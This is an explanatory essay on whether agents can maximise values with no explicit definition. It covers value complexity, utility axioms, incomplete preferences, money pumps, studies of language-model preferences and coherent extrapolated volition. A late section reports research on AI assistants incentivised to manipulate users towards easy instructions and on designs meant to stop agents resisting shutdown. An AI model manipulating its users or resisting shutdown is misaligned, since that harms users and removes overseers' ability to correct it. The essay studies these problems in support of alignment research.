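# Whether an agent can maximise values that cannot be explicitly defined, and what it can do instead

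## What it means to define a value and what it means to maximise one

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Its orthodox form is expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this theory an axiomatic basis in 1944. It assigns every possible outcome a number, higher for better, and holds that a rational agent takes the option with the highest average, weighted by probability. An agent that chooses this way is a maximiser. Economists use the model as an idealised picture of people. Researchers in artificial intelligence have often built such agents directly, by giving a program a scoring rule and having it search for actions that score well.

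Most of what people care about has no numerical score. Nobody has a formula for a good friendship or a fair trial, but people still pursue both. A maximiser seems to be in a worse position because it works by comparing scores, and it is unclear what it can do when nobody can say what the score is.

### Four ways to lack a definition

An explicit definition of a value is a statement that lets anyone work out any outcome's score without further judgement. For example, a library might define its overdue fines as ten pence a day, up to five pounds. Someone who complains that a value has no explicit definition may mean any of four things, each of which calls for a different remedy.

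A value may lack an explicit definition only because no one has written it down yet. A librarian who has already decided on a rule for fines can write it down in an afternoon, and a maximiser can then use it.

Or a definition may exist but be too long for anyone to write. The usual comparison is with recognising cats in photographs. People do this easily, so some rule must separate pictures with cats from the rest, but a programmer who tries to write that rule by hand will fail.

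Sometimes people can't state a value explicitly and can only define it indirectly, by giving examples ("more evenings like last Thursday") or naming a procedure that would settle the matter ("whatever the readers would vote for if they had seen the accounts"). An indirect definition can be one sentence long, so it may be easy to give even when the value itself is too long to write out.

The last possibility is that there is no settled fact to define. Wei Dai's *Outline of Possible Sources of Values* (2013) opens by saying that he does not know what his values are, or even how to find out. In the discussion beneath it, he lists eight things that "my utility function" could mean, including the function that fits his actual choices, the one his stated moral principles imply, the one he would adopt after thinking for a long time, and the one that represents his "real values". He leaves open whether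 there is any fact about his real values beyond his shifting intuitions. If these candidates disagree and no fact determines which is right, more evidence will not help. Someone has to choose one, or the agent has to work with incomplete preferences, under which some options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other.

### Why values resist definition

The best-known argument that human values are too long to write down comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. His *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner uses a wheelchair and cannot reach his aged mother in a burning building. The pump cannot take instructions in English, so he gives it a photograph of her and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from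 the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each added condition still allows other bad outcomes, because he also cares about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and many other things he would never think to list. Yudkowsky concludes that the complete list is finite but very long.

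Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that an AI which had to act well with no further information from humans would need a large amount of data in its preferences. It measures complexity in Kolmogorov's sense, as the length of the shortest program that produces the thing in question. Its first piece of evidence is a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people value for their own sake, including consciousness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. These values are hard to reduce to one another. For example, a weak happiness-maximiser might give people some freedom, since freer people are a little happier, but a powerful one would find something that serves happiness better, such as a large number of brains set to maximum pleasure, and would drop freedom altogether.

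Arbital also gives a counting argument that we are unlikely to find a short formula for human values. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, and fewer than 1 in 1,024 will compress even to 990 bytes. But this count applies to strings picked at random, and human values are not a random string, so the argument supports only a presumption against a short formula. The entry acknowledges that there is no central demonstration that every attempt at a short formula must fail.

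Learning about the world has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. That is why humans, who evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes, could later work out general relativity. If values have no such core, an agent that behaves well on three kinds of moral problem may still behave badly on a fourth.

In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his essay objecting to readers who took it as a prediction that machines would fail to understand human values. He wrote that the essay concerns how much information those values contain, and so how much it takes to make a machine pursue them. A language model that answers moral questions sensibly therefore does not refute him, but it does make pointing more practical, because the machine now contains something to point at. The complexity thesis does not rule out pointing, since Arbital restricts it to goals that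 someone writes in directly and sets aside "meta" solutions that send the AI to humans for the answer. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) also starts from the premise that our values look too complex to program, and suggests that the best hope may be a system that learns them.

According to Yudkowsky's second thesis, the fragility of value, a definition that is 95% right need not secure 95% of the value, which makes complexity a more serious problem. In *Value is Fragile* (2009) he imagines a mind that has nearly all of human morality but lacks boredom, and so spends the rest of time replaying one excellent experience. Another mind has all the right feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it has helped nobody. Arbital gives the example of a 1,000-byte specification that keeps 950 bytes but loses the requirement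 that someone be conscious, which makes the result worthless. The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly, which does not reach a person 90% similar to the friend.

It is unclear how general this is, and Katja Grace presents her post on the question, *But exactly how complex and fragile*, as an account of her own confusions. The standard examples all remove one item entirely and then optimise the rest without limit. An error could instead be small and diffuse, as in a mind that finds repetition slightly less tedious than people do, and such a mind would not obviously end up anywhere terrible. The strength of the optimisation also matters, since a librarian who undervalues novelty but chooses among ordinary purchases will only buy too many sequels.

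The same is true of the Outcome Pump. In Yudkowsky's coin example, resetting time on 99% of heads and 1% of tails turns even odds into 99 to 1 in favour of tails. Suppose an ordinary rescue starts out a thousand times more likely than an explosion that flings the mother clear. A 99-to-1 tilt towards the explosion would still leave the rescue about ten times more likely, so the pump would need a much stronger tilt to make the essay's ending the likely one.

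### Even a paper clip

Even goals that seem simple can be hard to define. The stock example of a simple goal is Nick Bostrom's paper-clip maximiser, a machine that turns everything within reach, people included, into paper clips. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks what would count as a paper clip. Do staples or C-clamps count? What about clips 20 nanometres long, clips that snap at a touch, or clips in a simulated world? The most awkward case is an object exactly like an ordinary paper clip that can never hold paper, because all the paper and all the people have been turned into more clips. If a clip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less dangerous.

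Giving the agent a sample paperclip and telling it to make more things like it does not help, because somebody must still specify which similarities matter. The new clips could resemble the sample in their history or in the dust on their surface. Petersen allows that an engineer might avoid this problem by specifying the alloy, shape and size, each to a given tolerance, without mentioning the clip's purpose.

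Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, does not think that technical terms can give a goal a fixed meaning. They get their meaning from other technical terms, and all of them depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. The definition of the metre, for instance, depends on the definitions of light, vacuum and the second. If an eighteenth-century chemist had stated a goal in terms of phlogiston, we would not know whether to follow his words as he understood them or as he would have revised them had he known what we know.

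I think one can grant Totschnig this point and still reject part of his conclusion. He shows that no specification can withstand every possible future change in our picture of the world. But a maximiser only needs a rule that gives an answer for the options it faces, and a rigid rule about alloys and tolerances does that, however foolish the answers look to us. A highly intelligent machine that rigid may be hard to imagine, but that doesn't show it is impossible. Petersen's questions do show that the words "paper clip" don't pick out a single metric. Many precise metrics fit the words and would lead a maximiser to build different things, so somebody has to choose one.

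A commenter on the Arbital entry asks how much depends on complexity. The commenter argues that even if every human were certain that they wanted only as much diamond as possible, we would still not be ready to commit irrevocably to one concrete specification of that wish.

### Comparing without a formula

In decision theory, a maximiser does not need a formula for the value before it can start, although the puzzle has so far assumed that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from preference, which is a comparison between two options. A utility function summarises these comparisons by giving each option a number, so that the better option always has the higher number. For any finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete (the agent can compare every pair) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and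 C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). The same encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that a theorist can take either utilities or preferences as basic and derive the other from them.

Maximising requires a way to compare options, which need not be a formula. Suppose a trusted librarian can tell which of two plans is better but cannot explain why. An agent with five plans can ask her to compare two of them, then compare the winner with the next plan, and so on. After four questions it has the plan she judges best, so it has maximised her judgement without using a score.

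An agent who is uncertain which outcome she will get must rank gambles as well as outcomes, because an order of outcomes cannot rank gambles. Suppose one gamble has even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another has even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. But if the numbers record only the order of the outcomes, we can relabel the 5 as a 10 without changing that order, and the second gamble then ranks higher with an average of 5.

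If she can, numbers with meaningful distances between them can represent her preferences. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and who finds a guaranteed trip to Bangkok as attractive as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, the lottery's expected utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok's utility is also 3/4.

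When people say an agent has a utility function, they can mean either a component of the agent or a description of its choices. In the classic design that tsvibt (2022) describes in *Descriptive vs. specifiable values*, the function is a component that scores predicted worlds, and an engineer changes it to make the agent pursue something else. Humans have no clear component of that kind, so a utility function can at most describe their choices. The explainer *Utility function* points out that several functions can fit the same choices, and that the agent may represent none of them.

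Doing without the formula reduces coverage. A formula scores every outcome, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a judge covers only the comparisons that someone puts to her. She is likely to be least reliable on the strange ones, which a powerful search is good at finding.

### A town library

A hypothetical example illustrates the remaining terms. An agent runs a town library, and the town cares about what the library does for its residents. This is the true value, even though nobody can state it explicitly. The agent therefore works from a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the true value. Here the proxy is the number of recorded visits.

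| Plan | Base probability | Proxy score (recorded visits) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: usual hours | 0.40 | 50 | 50 |
| B: evening hours | 0.30 | 60 | 58 |
| C: school sessions | 0.20 | 70 | 66 |
| D: reading clubs | 0.09 | 80 | 70 |
| E: paying people to walk in and out | 0.01 | 100 | −100 |

The second column is the base distribution, the probabilities with which the library would choose each plan in ordinary, trusted practice. Weighted by these probabilities, the proxy averages 60.2 and the true value averages 0.40 × 50 + 0.30 × 58 + 0.20 × 66 + 0.09 × 70 + 0.01 × (−100) = 55.9.

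An agent that maximises recorded visits picks E and gets −100. The proxy ranks the first four plans correctly but fails on the plan it scores highest. This pattern is called Goodhart's law.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a selection process favours high-scoring options over ordinary ones. One way to vary it is to change how many plans are drawn at random from the base distribution before keeping the one with the most recorded visits. The chance of ending up with E is 1% with one draw, about 10% with ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and about 63% with a hundred.

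KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the sum, over all plans, of the new probability times the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. An agent that keeps to ordinary practice has a divergence of 0. One that always picks D has a divergence of ln(1/0.09) ≈ 2.4, and one that always picks E has a divergence of ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6. The divergence measures how unusual the behaviour is but not whether it is good.

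The agent never sees the last column. If it could compare plans by true value, it would choose D and get 70. The library's usual way of choosing yields 55.9 on average, so a cleverer method needs to yield more than that.

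## Whether a maximiser needs a complete ranking

The trusted librarian could maximise without a formula because she could compare any two plans she was given. But suppose she compares a plan for a children's reading room with a plan for the town archive and, after careful thought, cannot say that either is better or that they are equally good. Expected utility theory rules this out for a rational agent through an axiom called completeness. Undefinable values threaten this axiom more than any of the others, so it matters whether an agent can give it up and still maximise.

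### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list its four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are the same two conditions as for outcomes, except that they now apply to lotteries as well. The other two, in their usual form, are:

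- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with a third lottery C.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that A is at least as good as B if and only if the average of u is at least as high under A as under B. The preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit, which we can choose freely, as with temperature scales.

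The proof begins as the traveller's example does, by finding the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that she likes exactly as much as Bangkok. Independence then lets us substitute this lottery wherever Bangkok appears as a prize. Every lottery over the three cities therefore reduces to a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and she prefers whichever gives her the higher chance of Cardiff.

The search for that lottery depends on her preferences being complete. Suppose she chooses Bangkok when the chance of Cardiff is below 0.6, chooses the lottery when it is above 0.9, and cannot rank the two in between. Her preferences are consistent, but they give Bangkok a range of possible utilities, from 0.6 to 0.9, rather than a single one.

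In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood classes transitivity and independence as coherence axioms, which restrict how an agent's preferences fit together, and completeness as a structure axiom, which requires the agent to have a preference between any two options. Completeness has to hold over an infinite set of lotteries, so the theorem applies only to agents with infinitely many preferences. Wedgwood doubts that a finite mind could have so many, and argues that rationality cannot require the impossible. Many decision theorists accept a weaker requirement, that there be at least one way to fill in the missing preferences without contradiction. There may be many such ways, each with its own utility function.

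### When neither option is better

The small-improvement argument, best known from the work of Ruth Chang, is meant to rule out the possibility that an agent who cannot rank two options regards them as equal. Wedgwood illustrates it with John Broome's example of someone choosing between a career in the army and a career in the church, where neither seems better. Adding $500 to the army salary clearly makes the army career better than it was. If the two careers had been equally good, the improved army career would now be better than the church. But the extra $500 does not settle the choice, so the careers were not equal, and the ranking has a gap between them.

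The argument's weak point is the claim that neither career is better. Perhaps one is better and the person cannot tell which. She would then be uncertain about a complete ranking, and more evidence could help her, whereas a true gap would leave nothing more to find out. Broome has explored another explanation, that "better than" is vague, so it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that the army is better. Chang herself holds that such options are related in a fourth way, besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls parity.

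An agent's designers don't need to decide between these explanations, because all of them leave the agent without a usable ranking today. There is also some evidence that people do have gaps in their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as showing that incomplete preferences exist, and give the example of someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom.

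In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell makes a separate argument that nobody can reduce a good person's understanding of how to live to a set of principles. However carefully someone drafts the rules, applying them mechanically will in some cases strike the good person as wrong. If McDowell is right, some values cannot be explicitly defined even in principle, at least not as a rule that people could state and apply.

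The good person might still have a complete ranking, with a definite verdict on every case, even if no rule produces her verdicts. An agent could then maximise by asking her. An explicit rule can also leave gaps. For example, "prefer a plan only if it is better for both children and historians" doesn't rank two plans when one is better for children and the other is better for historians. McDowell's argument casts doubt on the formula, while Chang's casts doubt on the complete ranking. A maximiser can manage without the formula much more easily than without the ranking.

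### Optimal and maximal options

In 1997 the economist Amartya Sen distinguished an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal option, which has no better alternative. The two coincide when the ranking is complete. If the ranking has gaps, there may be no optimal option, but any finite set of options still contains a maximal one, provided the preferences do not run in a circle. Sen illustrated this with Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it cannot rank them, even though both are maximal and starving is worse than either.

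Suppose the town library scores plans for a spare room on children's reading and the town archive, and nobody can say how much one is worth in terms of the other. X scores (8, 3), Y scores (5, 6) and Z scores (4, 2). X and Y each beat Z on both counts, so the library should drop Z. X is better for children and Y for the archive, so both are maximal and neither is optimal. Raising X to (8.1, 3) makes it better than the old X but still not better than Y, which is the small-improvement pattern again.

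Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under suitable conditions, an agent with incomplete preferences can still have a single utility function that gives a higher number to whichever option the agent prefers. But this function also ranks pairs that the agent leaves unranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) avoided these extra rankings by using a set of utility functions. On their account, A is at least as good as B exactly when A's average utility is at least as high as B's under every function in the set.

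In the library example, each function can be a weighted total that gives children's reading a weight of w and the archive a weight of 1 − w. Suppose the town will accept any w from 0.2 to 0.8. The table adds the improved X and a compromise plan, W.

| Plan | Children | Archive | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 3 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Improved X | 8.1 | 3 | 4.02 | 5.55 | 7.08 |
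| Y | 5 | 6 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Z | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| W | 6 | 4 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

X has the higher total when w is above 0.5 and Y when it is below, so the functions rank them differently and the gap remains. If the town agreed to narrow the range of w to between 0.4 and 0.6, X would have the higher total throughout that range once its children's score rose above 9.5. An agent can therefore have a partial ranking that becomes more complete as people settle more of the trade-off.

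Wedgwood describes the resulting rule of choice in two ways that he treats as the same. In one, an option is eligible if no other option is better according to every function. In the other, it is eligible if at least one function ranks it top. The two descriptions agree when there are only two options, but they can differ when there are more, as they do for W. No single plan beats W at every weight, since W scores higher than X at 0.2 and higher than Y at 0.8. But at every weight either X or Y scores higher than W, so no function ranks W top. A coin toss between X and Y would give average scores of (6.5, 4.5), both higher than W's. An agent that accepts any maximal option might pick W, so its designer has to specify which rule it should follow.

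The agent also needs a way to choose between X and Y. It can pick arbitrarily, or the designer can name a target region for the two scores (an aspiration set) and accept anything inside it. The blog post *Conceptual problems with utility functions* suggests that people use further values to make such choices. Its example is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In many splits, neither player could gain without the other losing, and people choose among these splits by their sense of fairness. A commenter replies that fairness could go into the utility function. That works if someone can say in advance how much fairness is worth against money, but the library could not state this kind of trade-off.

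When an agent chooses from a set of maximal options, adding an option can change which of the others are eligible. If only X and Y are available, both are eligible, but once the improved X is added, Y is still eligible and the old X is not. An observer might conclude that the agent had started to prefer Y to the old X, although neither plan had changed. Wedgwood uses this to argue that we cannot define preferences as choices, because a utility function must give each option the same number whatever else is available.

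### Money pumps

The usual argument that rational agents need coherent preferences is the money pump, in which a trader exploits an agent that lacks them. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it holds A, it will pay a penny to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It ends up with A again, three pence poorer, although it preferred what it received in each swap.

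The version for incomplete preferences needs only two swaps:

1. The library agent holds the improved X, with scores of (8.1, 3).
2. A trader offers it Y, at (5, 6). Neither plan is better, so the agent may accept, and it does.
3. The trader then offers the original X, at (8, 3). Neither this nor Y is better, so the agent may accept again, and it does.

The agent now holds a plan that is strictly worse than the one it gave up. But this pump is weaker than the one that exploits circular preferences, because the agent's preferences allowed both swaps but required neither.

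According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Johan Gustafsson (2022) gives the most extensive version of this argument. He uses a money pump to defend completeness and then uses completeness to derive transitivity, continuity and independence, so his case for those three depends on his defence of completeness. Elliott Thornley (2023) replied that an agent can avoid the pump by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. In the example, the agent may swap the improved X for Y, but it then refuses the original X, which is worse than the improved X it gave up. It ends with Y, which is not worse than what it had. Sami Petersen (2023), who is not the Petersen of the paper-clip questions, formalised this as a choice rule and argued that an agent with incomplete preferences cannot be money-pumped if it follows the rule.

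The rule makes the agent's choices depend on its past. Two agents with the same preferences could both hold Y and be offered the original X, and one would refuse because of an earlier trade while the other was free to accept. Gustafsson's argument rules this out by assuming decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to do now depends only on what can still happen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the replies strongly challenge that principle. Thornley takes no position on what rationality requires and asks only whether advanced AI systems will come to satisfy the axioms.

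The replies look sufficient for that practical question. An agent that can remember its trades can avoid this sort of sure loss without filling the gaps in its ranking. It gives up some flexibility, since after trading the improved X for Y it has to act as if Y were better than the original X. A simpler policy is to swap only for something strictly better. This also avoids the pump, but the agent may then keep whatever it started with.

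Coherence can also do an agent more harm than good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Camara (2022) that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can compute fully coherent choices in a reasonable time. An agent with such a utility function has to either approximate, or satisfy the axioms and do badly by its original aims.

### Whether any behaviour maximises something

We can easily describe the exploited library agent as a perfect maximiser by giving it a utility function that assigns 1 to the entire history in which it makes both swaps and 0 to every other history. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the same trick works for any sequence of actions, and that even an "agent" that does nothing counts as a maximiser by this standard. If this is all that maximising means, we can't predict anything about what an agent will do from knowing that it is a maximiser.

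The theorem does exclude some behaviour once we fix what counts as an outcome. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If only the money matters, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u($1m) is greater than 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0). The second implies the reverse, so no utility function over amounts of money fits both preferences.

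Someone could defend these people by saying that "nothing, after turning down a certain million" is a worse outcome than plain "nothing". That may well describe how they feel, but Wedgwood points out that a similar move, making each option's identity depend on its alternatives, undermines the theorem. The proof requires the same outcomes to appear as prizes in many different lotteries, and an outcome that can exist in only one situation can't. So if we redescribe outcomes freely, we can always call the agent a maximiser, but we can no longer use the theorem to show that it had to be one.

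A more useful test is whether a fairly simple utility function, over things we can identify in advance, predicts choices the agent has not yet made. A hospital manager passes this test if she always chooses the plan that saves more lives, but a rock does not. The test also bears on money pumps, which reveal a problem only if the agent cares about which plan it ends up with. They would not reveal one in an agent that enjoyed trading for its own sake.

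### Preferences, reasons and goodness

Even a complete and consistent ranking might be the wrong thing to maximise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise what they call the preferentist approach to AI alignment, which represents human values as preferences, treats rationality as maximising their satisfaction, and has AI systems do the same on people's behalf. In practice, researchers often assume that a person chooses option c with probability proportional to exp(β × E[U(c)]), where U is the person's utility function and β is 0 for random choice and higher the more reliably the person picks the better option. A system then infers U from the person's choices. If the person has no single U, the method will return one anyway, and the system will pursue outcomes the person has not yet formed a view on.

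They also object that a preference shows only that someone ranks one thing above another, not why. People construct preferences from reasons, using concepts such as honesty or health, and these reasons guide them in new situations. They propose modelling human decisions in three steps: evaluate the options by each value separately, combine the evaluations where the person is willing to, and then choose, leaving gaps where the values do not combine.

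For AI systems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest preferences that are complete only within a context, such as a given instruction from a user. An assistant that maximised its total score for carrying out instructions over time would have an incentive to steer its user towards easy ones. To remove this incentive, they would let the assistant rank courses of events only when the sequence of instructions is the same, and leave courses with different instructions unranked against each other. Thornley (2024) had similarly used incomplete preferences to design agents that do not resist being switched off. But an assistant may choose either of two unranked courses, so one with no preference for manipulating its user has no preference against it either. Its rule for choosing between unranked courses must therefore help to prevent manipulation. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such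 preferences into systems at scale.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to institutions such as companies and markets. For example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric on a platform, then a count of daily active users, then quarterly revenue. Preference data cannot show where this goes wrong, since compulsive scrolling and real interest produce the same clicks. Economists have tried to exclude choices made under addiction or misinformation, but to do so they need a view about which conditions distort a choice, and they cannot get that from the preferences themselves.

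Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record what a value is for and how it supports other values. An assistant with such a model might work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not just the longest possible life. They describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Such a model could help an agent extend a value to new cases, which is the hard part when the value has no definition. But knowing the reasons on both sides does not guarantee a ranking. The librarian can explain why the archive and the reading room each matter and still be unable to choose between them.

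Wedgwood rejects preference satisfaction on different grounds. He considers whether preferences are likings, choices or judgements of value. Likings conflict even in rational people, as when someone enjoys a friend's wit and dislikes his callousness. Choices vary with the menu, as the improved X showed. Judgements that one option is better than another can also mislead. Suppose someone thinks there is a 51% chance that A is better than B by 1 unit and a 49% chance that B is better than A by 100. She believes that A is probably better, yet she should choose B, because its expected advantage is 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 1 = 48.49. Wedgwood concludes that rational choice maximises expected goodness and that preferences have no further role in explaining it.

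This view suits an agent trying to serve a value nobody can define, because it makes the value something the agent can be wrong about and can gather evidence on. It doesn't guarantee a complete ranking, though. Wedgwood accepts that the relevant kind of goodness, which he calls choiceworthiness, sometimes ranks options only partially, and that an option's choiceworthiness depends on what else is available. He also notes that someone may reasonably prefer 100 units of an ordinary good for certain to even odds of 0 and 201, though the gamble averages 100.5, so choiceworthiness must be a special measure that already allows for caution about risk. He leaves a full account of it to later work, so a designer who accepts his theory still has no definition to give a machine.

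### Whether trained models have stable rankings

A language model's choices might fit a utility function even though nobody wrote one into it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions, asked which it would prefer, and allowed it to answer only "A" or "B". Since 500 descriptions make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select the most informative ones, then asked about each of those repeatedly and in both orders.

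They then fitted each outcome's utility as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The model's probability of preferring x to y is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For example, if x's mean is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 1, the model should pick x about 76% of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a fair coin. Larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the average utility of the prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted rankings can therefore help predict answers to a different kind of question, though far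 from perfectly.

A coherent ranking can still be bad. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which proposes testing models against the axioms of choice theory, notes more generally that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have a terrible utility function.

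*Incoherent Values?* (2026) suggests that the rankings are also less orderly than these results imply. It varied outcomes in steps, or tiers, and found that models answered single questions decisively but their answers did not consistently follow the order of the tiers. A model might strongly prefer tier 5 to tier 3 but also prefer tier 4 to tier 5. A utility function can fit those answers because they do not form a circle, but the preference does not rise or fall steadily with the tier. One model, GLM-4.5 Base, scored 99% on a measure of whether its choices were statistically predictable but only 10% on strict monotonicity, meaning steady movement in one direction. A test for circles would not detect this pattern, so the finding is consistent with the low rate of circles in *Utility Engineering*.

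*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) studies another kind of incoherence, in the mistakes models make on tasks with known right answers. It splits a model's error into bias, the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance, the tendency to make different ones. It measures incoherence as variance divided by total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and a model whose answers are right on average but scattered scores 1.

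The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions, generally with at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend for hard questions was noisy. Averaging several o4-mini answers reduced variance roughly in inverse proportion to the number averaged.

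Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable systems may fail more through unpredictable accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The blog post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that they switch between their technical measure of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word, and *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not determine the conclusion. The objection about meaning is relevant here because a model could rank all 500 of Mazeika's outcomes consistently and still give scattered answers to hard physics questions, so the two studies do not measure the same thing. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear targets because bias is hard to define without one, so their main results do not cover values that nobody can define. Both studies used models released by the middle of 2025.

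*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that the preferences it elicited from language models depended on the form of the question and the choice of model, and recommends checking them against human judgements. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models' stated preferences differed substantially from the ones their choices revealed. People also show framing effects, so some inconsistency is not unique to models.

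The evidence on completeness is weaker than the reported scores suggest. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which had models choose between portfolios, reports near-perfect completeness for most of them. The models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that a preference between two options should not depend on what else is available. An agent that picks from a set of maximal options could fail this requirement, although noise and framing could produce the same failure. Mazeika and colleagues measured decisiveness, which they describe as only a proxy for completeness. When a model must answer A or B, it cannot report a gap in its ranking. If it always picks the first option listed, averaging over both orders gives 50%, which looks the same as indifference. The small-improvement argument suggests a better test, in which a researcher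 finds two outcomes between which a model splits its answers evenly, improves one slightly, and asks again. If the model was indifferent, its answers should move towards the improved outcome. If it had a gap, they may stay where they were, even though the model reliably prefers the improved outcome to the original.

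## Defining a value by naming a procedure that would find it

Designers who cannot write down a ranking can still define it indirectly. "The millionth digit of pi" specifies a single digit, even for someone who doesn't know what it is. Similarly, designers can tell an agent to maximise whatever a certain procedure would return.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post, compares defining a value this way to defining n as the number of primes below 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody can count those primes, but the definition still picks out exactly one number. The prime number theorem implies that roughly one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers in that range is prime, and an agent whose plans depended on n could work from that estimate.

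Nick Bostrom named this approach indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of defining an AI's values as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also considers telling an AI to do whatever is morally right and leaving it to find out what that is. Such an AI might do things no human would want, if morality turned out to require them. The proposals below start instead from what people would want.

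### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known procedure comes from Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, roughly what he would want if he knew the facts, is box B. Getting from Fred's mind to his volition takes a rule, which Yudkowsky calls a dynamic. Some rules are unacceptable. Fred would presumably object, for example, to a rule that replaced him with an imaginary potted plant and took the movement of its leaves as the answer.

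Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should act on the volition of humankind as a whole. It would work out what people would wish for if:

- They knew more. Fred would know where the diamond was.
- They thought faster. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes would, after another week's thought, see a simpler way.
- They were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by the wish once his hatred faded. The wish then does not count.
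- They had grown up farther together. The AI should extrapolate people who talk and argue with one another, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

An extrapolation can be unreliable in several ways. Yudkowsky uses "spread" to mean that it could come out differently, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" means that it contradicts itself, so that you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now, ranging from results you would readily agree with to ones you would find incomprehensible.

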